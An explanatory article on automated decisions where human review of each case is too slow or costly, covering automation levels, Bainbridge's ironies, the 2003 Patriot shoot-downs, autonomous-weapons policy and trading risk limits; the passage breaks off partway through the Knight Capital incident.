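# Automated decisions where human review is too slow or too costly

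## When a person cannot take part in every decision

Automated decision-making is the use of machines, mostly computer programs, to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether to allow a card payment, whether to take down a post, or when to brake. Many designers assume that a person will take part in each decision to catch the machine's mistakes. Some decisions have to be made too quickly for that. An airbag, for example, has to open before the driver realizes there is a crash. Other decisions could each wait for a person, but there are millions of them, and no employer could afford to have people review them all. People can still have a role in such systems other than approving each case.

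A household thermostat can illustrate the main ways to divide decisions between a person and a machine. In a human-in-the-loop design, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. A thermostat of this type would alert its owner whenever the room cooled and light the boiler only with the owner's permission. Under supervisory control, which some writers call human-on-the-loop, a person sets goals and limits, watches a machine that acts by itself, and steps in when needed. Ordinary thermostats work this way. The owner chooses 20 degrees, the device switches the boiler on and off all day, and the owner turns the dial if the room feels wrong. With exception handling, the machine decides routine cases and passes only unusual ones to a person. A thermostat of this type would run the boiler unattended and send the owner a message if the room kept cooling while the boiler was running.

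In machine learning, "human-in-the-loop" often means nearly the opposite of what it means in the stricter engineering sense. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, apply it to systems in which the machine decides and people supply labels or corrections, such as a program that recommends videos. In the engineering sense, that program has no human in the loop. The paper proposes "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the person decides and the machine advises, such as a program that warns a physician against giving steroids to a diabetic patient.

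### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Signals can arrive late or garbled, so an operator often does better to give the machine a short task and let it finish than to steer every movement. The report listed ten levels of how much an operator can hand over to the machine. The table shows the version that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made standard.

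| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
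| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop. Level 6 introduces a veto window, the time in which a person can stop an automatic action before it happens. If the person doesn't respond because they are asleep, distracted or overloaded, the action goes ahead at level 6, whereas at level 5 it would not. From level 7 upwards, a person can only learn of the decision afterwards. Exception handling has no level of its own, because one machine may work at level 10 for most cases and at level 4 for the rest. It is therefore safer to assign a level to a type of decision than to a whole device.

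Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can pick a different level of automation for each stage. For example, a car's navigation system collects and analyses traffic data automatically and proposes a route at level 4, but the driver still drives the car.

Studies do not all agree on which stages of a decision to automate. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, conclude from a literature review that automating information collection, analysis and execution brings more benefit and fewer problems than automating the choice itself. The usual explanation is that people who did not make the choice lose track of the situation, and then take over badly when the machine fails. Yet in the dynamic control task of *Level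 of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators had a lower workload and understood the situation better when the machine selected among the options, although overall performance rose only slightly. Adding a person to a step also does not always improve it. In the same experiment, performance was significantly worse when person and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone.

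### Human control as a separate dimension

On the ten-level scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a mistake that has misled designers for forty years. He notes that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously readers took the levels, and that a 2012 US Defense Science Board report called them an unproductive basis for a development plan. Shneiderman instead puts human control and automation on separate axes, so that a design can score high on both.

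One of Shneiderman's examples is the thermostat, which runs by itself but lets the owner see the temperature and the setting, change the setting, and hear the boiler respond. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch a different focus point if the camera has focused on the wrong object. His most detailed example is the pump that lets hospital patients dose themselves with painkillers. The patient squeezes a trigger for more, because sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. An interlock then blocks any further dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over a period of one to four hours. These are hard limits, which are set in advance and which the machine cannot exceed. Shneiderman would also like the pump to adjust doses to the patient's condition, and a control centre to monitor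 hundreds of pumps at once.

He allows exceptions at both extremes. People should play the piano and ride bicycles themselves, since doing these things is the point. The other extreme is what he calls "rapid action", which includes airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons. No one has time to intervene in these, so he accepts high automation with little human control. But he demands extremely careful design and extensive testing beforehand, and monitoring of the devices in use so that engineers can keep refining them.

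Shneiderman also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of the first is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and the airlines' pilots were not trained to override it. To guard against the second, an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

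The framework is a useful correction, but it does less for case-by-case review than the phrase "high human control" suggests. A thermostat's owner sets the temperature but doesn't decide each time whether the boiler fires. For fast decisions, Shneiderman favours supervisory control with hard limits, which preserves human control over the terms on which the machine decides. He lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to be done. His exception also concerns only speed, so it does not obviously cover a system that makes ten million unhurried decisions a day.

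### Scale and efficiency as criteria

Irons and colleagues compiled 18 criteria from the literature to give organisations a simple way to choose between automation (the machine completes the task), augmentation (the machine informs a person who decides) and collaboration (person and machine work towards a decision in repeated exchanges). The criteria include the number of decisions, their complexity and uncertainty, the stakes, the need to maintain workers' skills, and whether people enjoy the work.

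Irons and colleagues call the need for scale perhaps the strongest reason to automate, because people can process only so much information without automation. They point out that hybrid approaches still leave some cases to run with no human intervention, whether people split the load with the machine, write rules for different types of case, or decide on a whole batch at once. Efficiency, the need to do the same work with less time or money, also favours automation, although a person may later have to correct the machine's errors at considerable cost. Collaboration between people and machines can reduce efficiency because the exchanges add work.

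The group then turned the criteria into a scoring sheet. An answer that favoured automation scored 0, one that favoured keeping a person involved scored 2, and one that favoured collaboration scored 4, with weights for importance. They tried it on nine tasks from three scientific fields. Only photographing museum specimens and their labels scored low enough (16, against 24 to 35 for the others) to be a good candidate for automation. This was a first trial, and the scorers gave directly opposite answers about a fifth of the time before they settled their differences. A more basic limitation is that the sheet treats the need for scale as one item in a sum, with a third as much weight as high stakes. As a result, five of the six tasks that needed scale still came out as work for a person with machine support. Adding up points is reasonable for weighing preferences, but scores on the other 17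 criteria cannot make up for a shortage of people to do the work.

### Three conditions for reviewing every case

Human review of each case works only if it can be done on time, with the staff available, and is useful enough to be worth doing. A design that fails any of these conditions needs another arrangement, however desirable human review might be.

The deadline condition is that a person must be able to notice a case, understand it, decide and act before the decision takes effect or is no longer useful. Designers easily underestimate the time needed to understand a case. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. She also gave rough boundaries for industrial plants. Manual shut-down is usable if the process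 can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that the plant should not be built. When failures develop at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think about them. If the emergency calls for more actions than a person can perform in the time, the machine has to perform some of them.

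The staffing condition is a multiplication:

number of decisions × time per review ≤ available staff hours

A service that makes 10 million decisions a day, with 30 seconds of review for each, would need about 83,000 staff hours of review every day. A reviewer who spends 6.5 hours per shift reviewing can cover 780 cases, so the service would need about 12,800 reviewers at work each day. If they work five days in seven, it must employ about 17,900, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Decisions also arrive unevenly, so a staff sized for the average load falls behind at every peak, and the resulting queue can make cases fail the deadline condition when they would have met it on a quiet day.

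At three seconds per case, the same service would need only about 1,280 reviewers a day, but few decisions worth reviewing can be judged that quickly. There is some early evidence that careful checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

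The value condition compares what a review prevents with what it costs:

error rate × chance that the reviewer catches the error × loss per error > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

Suppose that the machine errs in 0.1% of cases, that an error costs $500 on average, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $500 = $0.40. If it takes thirty seconds at $30 an hour, it costs $0.25, so it is worth doing as long as delay and wrongly blocked decisions cost less than the remaining $0.15 per review. If each wrongly blocked decision costs $50, reviewers who block just 0.3% of correct decisions use up that margin.

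The result is just as sensitive to the other terms, as a few variations on the example show. The last row covers the case where the machine can pick out the tenth of its decisions that contains 80% of its errors, and people review only that tenth.

| Case | Error rate among reviewed decisions | Catch rate | Loss prevented per review | Margin over $0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1% | 80% | $0.40 | +$0.15 |
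| Machine makes half as many errors | 0.05% | 80% | $0.20 | −$0.05 |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | 0.1% | 40% | $0.20 | −$0.05 |
| Both | 0.05% | 40% | $0.10 | −$0.15 |
| Review of the riskiest tenth only | 0.8% | 80% | $3.20 | +$2.95 |

Human review becomes harder to justify as a machine improves. It probably also becomes less effective, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), they tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and after many harmless requests they approve the next one unread (approval fatigue). A maturing system therefore tends to drift toward the lower rows of the table unless somebody changes the arrangement.

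The bottom row shows why exception handling is attractive. Reviewing everything would prevent $4 million of loss a day for $2.5 million in wages. Reviewing the riskiest tenth prevents $3.2 million for $250,000, with about 1,280 reviewers. However, 3,600 errors a day get through instead of 2,000, and 2,000 of those 3,600 are in decisions that no person reviews. Exception handling also depends entirely on the machine's ability to identify its own doubtful decisions.

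An average loss of $500 may consist of many trivial errors and a few ruinous ones, in which case the potential loss is a better guide than the error rate to which decisions people should review. The calculation also depends on who does it, because an operator that counts only its own losses will find review less worthwhile than the people who bear the rest of the harm would.

### Bainbridge's ironies

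An engineer whose system fails one of the conditions will usually automate the routine decisions and leave the rest to people. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is the classic account of why the remaining work is so difficult. It deals with process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

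She starts from the designer's view that the operator is unreliable and should be removed. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator, who gets an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. These tasks come down to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Somebody who has spent years watching the controller may have become inexperienced again. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they don't often use. They usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that an operator should then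 be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has eroded his skill and suddenly given him a lot to do. She added that the first generation of automated plants had the temporary advantage of being supervised by former manual operators, whose successors would never have had that practice.

Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Citing wartime and post-war vigilance research, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so Bainbridge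 wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge also identifies a logical problem with case-by-case review, apart from the problem of attention. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. A person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, there is no good reason to prefer that judgement when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers can slow the computer down and make it use methods that a person can follow, but this sacrifices some of the performance that justified using it.

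She proposed that a system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Stopping is the most common fallback when a system can neither decide nor reach a person. She also suggested that operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

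Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment, and some of the studies it cites show limits to its argument. In one, people controlled a simple system better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, so automation can help an operator who has too much to do. A reviewer of separate cases, such as payments or posts, also doesn't need to keep track of a changing system the way a plant operator does. Still, others saw the same pattern. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from three fields that depend on technology to find where the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use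 "irony" to mean a solution that makes its problem bigger, and extend the idea to the standard remedies of training, procedures and design, including Bainbridge's own.

Bainbridge's argument applies to every replacement for case-by-case review, because each still needs people, usually for the rare or difficult part. A supervisor with a veto has to spot one wrong action in a long run of right ones. A specialist who receives only the uncertain cases no longer sees the ordinary ones from which she learned what is normal. Someone called in to help a machine does not know how the situation developed. Limits fixed in advance still require people to choose the numbers and to restart the system after a stop, and they do this too rarely to get practice. People who must correct the decisions that affect them have no training and may encounter the system only once in their lives. If a second machine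 does the reviewing, someone still has to notice when it fails. The argument counts least against review after the fact, since Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure, but by then the decision has already taken effect.

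## Missile defence with a human veto

Warships and air-defence batteries have automatic modes because an incoming missile may leave the crew too little time to detect it, identify it, decide and fire. In an automatic mode the machine fires unless a person stops it, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The safe shutdown Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants would not work here, because a defence that shuts down when nobody responds lets the missile through.

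### The time budget

An anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. A radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometres, where a is the height of the antenna and m the height of the missile, both in metres. With an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that distance is about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers it in about 83 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s takes about 28 seconds.

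The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the system needs 10 seconds to detect, track and classify the missile, the interceptor averages 1,000 m/s, and it must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. (These are round numbers for illustration, not those of a particular weapon.) The slower missile reaches the 5 km line after 67 seconds. The interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch by second 62. The system uses the first 10 seconds, so a person has 52 seconds to decide. For the faster missile, the same calculation gives 7 seconds.

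A crew would also like time to fire again if the first interceptor misses. If it takes 3 seconds to see whether the first one hit, the time left for a human veto shrinks further.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First sight at 25 km to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Latest launch for a single shot | 62 s | 17 s |
| Time left for a person to decide | 52 s | 7 s |
| Latest launch that leaves time for a second shot | 51 s | 2 s |
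| Time left for a person to decide | 41 s | none |

A ship would have to launch its first interceptor 2 seconds after detecting the faster missile to have time to launch a second if the first missed. The system would not yet have classified the target, so even a fully automatic defence could not launch that early and would have to launch two interceptors together.

When several missiles arrive at once, the crew may also be too small. An operator who needs 10 seconds for each missile can deal with five of the slower ones in 52 seconds, and a sixth gets through unless the system fires automatically. Attackers can exploit this with a saturation attack, in which they send more missiles than the defenders can handle.

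Guns leave the least time for human review. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as a last defence, has an effective range of roughly 1.5 km. A missile crosses that distance in 5 seconds at 300 m/s and in less than 2 seconds at 900 m/s. Nobody can approve such shots one by one, so the crew has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself.

### What the operator authorises and what the operator can stop

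Phalanx has its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it finds a target, calculates from the target's speed and course whether it threatens the ship, fires, and tracks the bullets to correct its aim. In manual mode it follows the same steps but waits for the operator to press a button before firing. The crew authorises firing in advance mainly by switching the gun to automatic. The operator can see on a control panel that the gun has a target and can order it to hold fire, but has only a few seconds to do so. Taking the gun out of automatic mode before a friendly aircraft comes near protects the aircraft more reliably.

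Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to missiles with a much longer range, so its crews have more time but must decide more in advance. Scharre (2018), a former Pentagon official, describes how it works in *Army of None*. Commanders write "doctrine statements", rules for which radar tracks the system may engage, based on factors such as speed, height and heading. In some modes the system prepares a shot, but a person must order it. In Auto-Special mode, it fires on any track that fits the rules. The crew watches the tracks on screens below deck and can break off an engagement or block all launches with a fire-inhibit switch.

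Patriot is the US Army's land-based equivalent. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where operators see each track as a symbol showing how the computer has classified it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator orders every launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at tracks that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. People therefore authorise the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the choice of mode in advance. During the veto window, the operators' main evidence is the symbol the computer has chosen, so they need another source of information to discover that it is wrong.

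### The 2003 Patriot shoot-downs

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown, which killed the pilot and navigator.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Tornado strike aircraft was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It carried an IFF (identification friend or foe) transponder, which answers a coded radio query so that friendly forces can recognise the aircraft. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the aircrew later confirmed that its switches were set correctly.

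Near the base, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer compared its flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria, based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, were very broad, and the Tornado met them. The operators' screen displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

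The board of inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and covered little about the threat from Iraq or false alarms. The crew launched the missile themselves, so the decision was formally human, but their training had made launching the expected response when holding fire would have been most useful.

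Several other protections had already failed. The Tornado's transponder probably had a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. The board thought a crew with a wider view would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The planners had also written the return procedures without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

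Officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the failed transponder led to the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, and the firing doctrine and training. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, also told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British account is more convincing, because fixing the transponder would have left the broad criteria and the training unchanged for the next aircraft with a fault.

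On 2 April a Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified a fighter as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When a missile track appeared, an officer at headquarters told them to bring the launchers to "ready". He did not order them to fire, but one battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as its launchers were ready. If that account is right, the standby setting was the only veto, and the officer removed it without realising that he was authorising a launch.

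Fox News reported a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents together with Patriot's performance against missiles. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements were confirmed successes and the other was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board also found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It thought this design was necessary for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq those nine missiles appeared over 30 days among some 41,000 coalition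 aircraft sorties.

A low error rate can still mean that a large share of shots are mistakes. Two wrong shoot-downs in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But only nine missiles needed shooting down, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. If there had been 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate over the same number of sorties would have put two mistakes among 902 engagements. The same mode can therefore suit a heavy missile attack but be a poor choice when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

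The British board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's transponder fails and closer coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should confirm its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should respond to every type of transponder failure. The ministry reported in May 2004 that work on these recommendations was under way. In the United States, the Defense Science Board asked for a repair of the encrypted IFF mode, safe return corridors for aircraft and better sharing of data between air-defence systems. It said that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem. For Patriot, it recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

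### Vigilance decrement and automation bias

More operator control helps only if operators notice mistakes and are prepared to act on them. Experiments have found weaknesses in both respects.

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection during long watches, in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). The Royal Air Force had asked how long its radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. Mackworth's volunteers sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second and about 28% in the last. When volunteers alternated half an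 hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline did not appear.

Mackworth's task was easier than a Patriot operator's in one respect, because a double step came every two or three minutes. An operator with a veto may wait weeks for an error without knowing what it will look like. But a control station has alarms, company and other work, which may help people stay alert. There is no sign in the British inquiry that the crew in Kuwait failed to notice anything. They saw the symbol, queried the track and responded within a minute. The vigilance decrement is a good reason to doubt that a person can watch for rare errors all day, but it does not explain the loss of the Tornado.

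Automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, is closer to what happened. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) on students using a simplified flight simulator. The students had to keep a target in view while watching a set of gauges and responding to certain readings. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these readings and recommended a response. The aid was usually right, but the students knew that the gauges were always right.

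When the aid failed to announce a reading, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. In a later experiment, the same researchers found fewer such errors among students they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

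The Patriot crew were professionals who believed their lives were at stake, so the students' percentages do not carry over to them. They were also in a harder position than the students, because they had no gauge that was always right. The missing IFF response was consistent with the computer's wrong classification, and the weak connection to headquarters deprived them of the information most likely to contradict it. Their training had also taught them the habit that counted as an error in the experiment. Most of the evidence in front of them was misleading, so it would be unfair to blame the shoot-down on operators neglecting it.

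### Whether an unused veto counts as control

Operators of a good defensive system will rarely use their veto, and people disagree about whether such a veto gives the operators control over the weapon.

Some people locate human control in the decisions made before a weapon is active. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that talk of humans in or on "the loop" implies a continuous oversight which even conventional weapons do not have, since a gun crew cannot call back a shell. On this view, the important human judgement is the decision to authorise force before deployment, for which a commander is accountable. The commander of an air-defence battery chooses where to put it, what it may shoot at and when it may fire automatically, and the veto is an additional safeguard. Rare use of the veto may simply mean that these choices were good. Even a perfect Patriot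 operator would have needed to stop only a handful of engagements in the whole war.

The opposite view is that a veto gives the operator control only if they can tell that a shot is wrong, have time to stop it, and are willing to do so. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but they had little independent information and their training discouraged delay. A nominal veto can also shift blame onto the operator, who could in theory have stopped the shot. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person who had little control over its behaviour.

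Holding fire can also kill people. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill ten people at the battery, while a mistaken shot would kill the two people in an aircraft. If p is the probability that the track is a missile, firing minimises expected deaths when 10 × p is greater than 2 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above about 17%. A crew that fires on a doubtful track may therefore be reasoning correctly. But the crew needs a sound estimate of p, and in a sky with thousands of friendly sorties for each enemy missile, p may be far lower than the symbol on the screen suggests. Few people could work this out in a minute, so those who set the criteria have to do it for the crew.

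Requiring a person to approve every shot would not eliminate mistaken attacks. In July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, gave the order to shoot down an aircraft that was in fact an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people on board were killed. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them.

On the evidence of 2003, people exercised most of their control over Patriot through decisions they made beforehand, and most of the failures also lay in those decisions. People had chosen the broad criteria, the self-defence rules, the return routes and the content of the training, without having to decide within a minute. This supports the advocates of advance authorisation, but it also commits them to revising those decisions whenever the mix of friendly and hostile traffic changes. How often crews use the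 veto reveals little about its value, because that frequency depends on how often the system is wrong. It would be better to run exercises that mix simulated false tracks with real and simulated threats, and count how many wrong shots the crews stop and how many right ones they block.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on these systems in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. In the wording that Human Rights Watch (2023) examined, the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before it is developed and again before it is used in the field.

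The 2023 edition exempts some defensive systems from this review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the exemption covers operator-supervised systems that protect bases and the people on them from "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire only at materiel (equipment such as missiles and aircraft, not people). The exemption also covers the defence of vehicles and ships with people on board. "Operator-supervised" means that an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The definition does not set a minimum time for the operator to act or require the operator to have any information besides the machine's own, so a crew in the position of the one in Kuwait would probably qualify as supervisors.

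The rule has widened somewhat. The Department of Defense's earlier wording allowed human-supervised systems to defend "manned" installations and platforms against such attacks, and ruled out humans as targets. The 2023 edition also allowed them to defend drones and robotic vehicles. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop armed ground robots, as long as their self-defence weapons target equipment.

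The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which they may do by setting the terms in advance. Many people believe that it requires a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point, and calls this simply wrong. The causes of failure listed in the directive's glossary, as Human Rights Watch notes, include human error, degraded communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, all of which played a part in the loss of the Tornado.

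The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gives the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and then requires a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no report of a completed update had appeared by late November. The January 2023 edition, which is the latest according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, therefore seems to remain in force.

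There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Before a conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 21 November, the members compromised and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026. Until governments agree on firmer rules, each decides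 for itself how much time and information an operator must have for a veto to count as human control.

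## Automated trading with limits set in advance

Unlike a missile defence, a stock exchange can usually stop when something goes wrong. Delaying an order for a minute may cost the trader some profit but rarely does worse harm. Trading firms and exchanges therefore rely on hard limits and automatic halts instead of reviewing each order. A hard limit works even if nobody is watching, whereas a supervisor with a veto window has to notice a mistake to prevent it. But hard limits only cover the quantities that somebody thought to limit, and some of the largest trading accidents happened at firms that had many limits.

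### Orders too fast and too numerous to approve

The fastest trading firms measure their computers' reactions in microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. In that time, a program that reacts in 10 microseconds could respond to 25,000 price changes. If a trader had to review each order, the price that prompted it would usually change before they finished reading.

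A large trade typically starts as a "parent" order, such as an instruction to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day. Software then splits it into many small "child" orders and chooses when and where to send each one. A trader has time to check and approve the parent order, but not each child order.

For child orders, engineers test the software beforehand, and risk managers set limits on the price and size of an order, the number of orders per second, and the firm's total position. A program checks every order and rejects any that would exceed these limits. While the market is open, staff watch the totals and can use a kill switch, which blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting. Exchanges also halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

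### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, made many of these limits compulsory in November 2010. Its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Some of these brokers had been letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the broker above a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer cannot switch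 them off. SEC staff guidance also lists other controls, including limiting access to the trading systems to authorised people and sending surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The SEC let each broker set its own thresholds, since a sensible limit for a large bank would be useless for a small firm. A broker can therefore have every required control and still set its thresholds badly. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reported in *Market Access* that some firms had inappropriate capital thresholds, others relied on a vendor's limits without understanding how they worked, and some weren't sure what their own thresholds were.

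### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares and had been subject to the Market Access Rule for about a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was in old code that Knight had left on its order router, the program that split parent orders into child orders.

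The old code, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 they installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the software flag that used to switch Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

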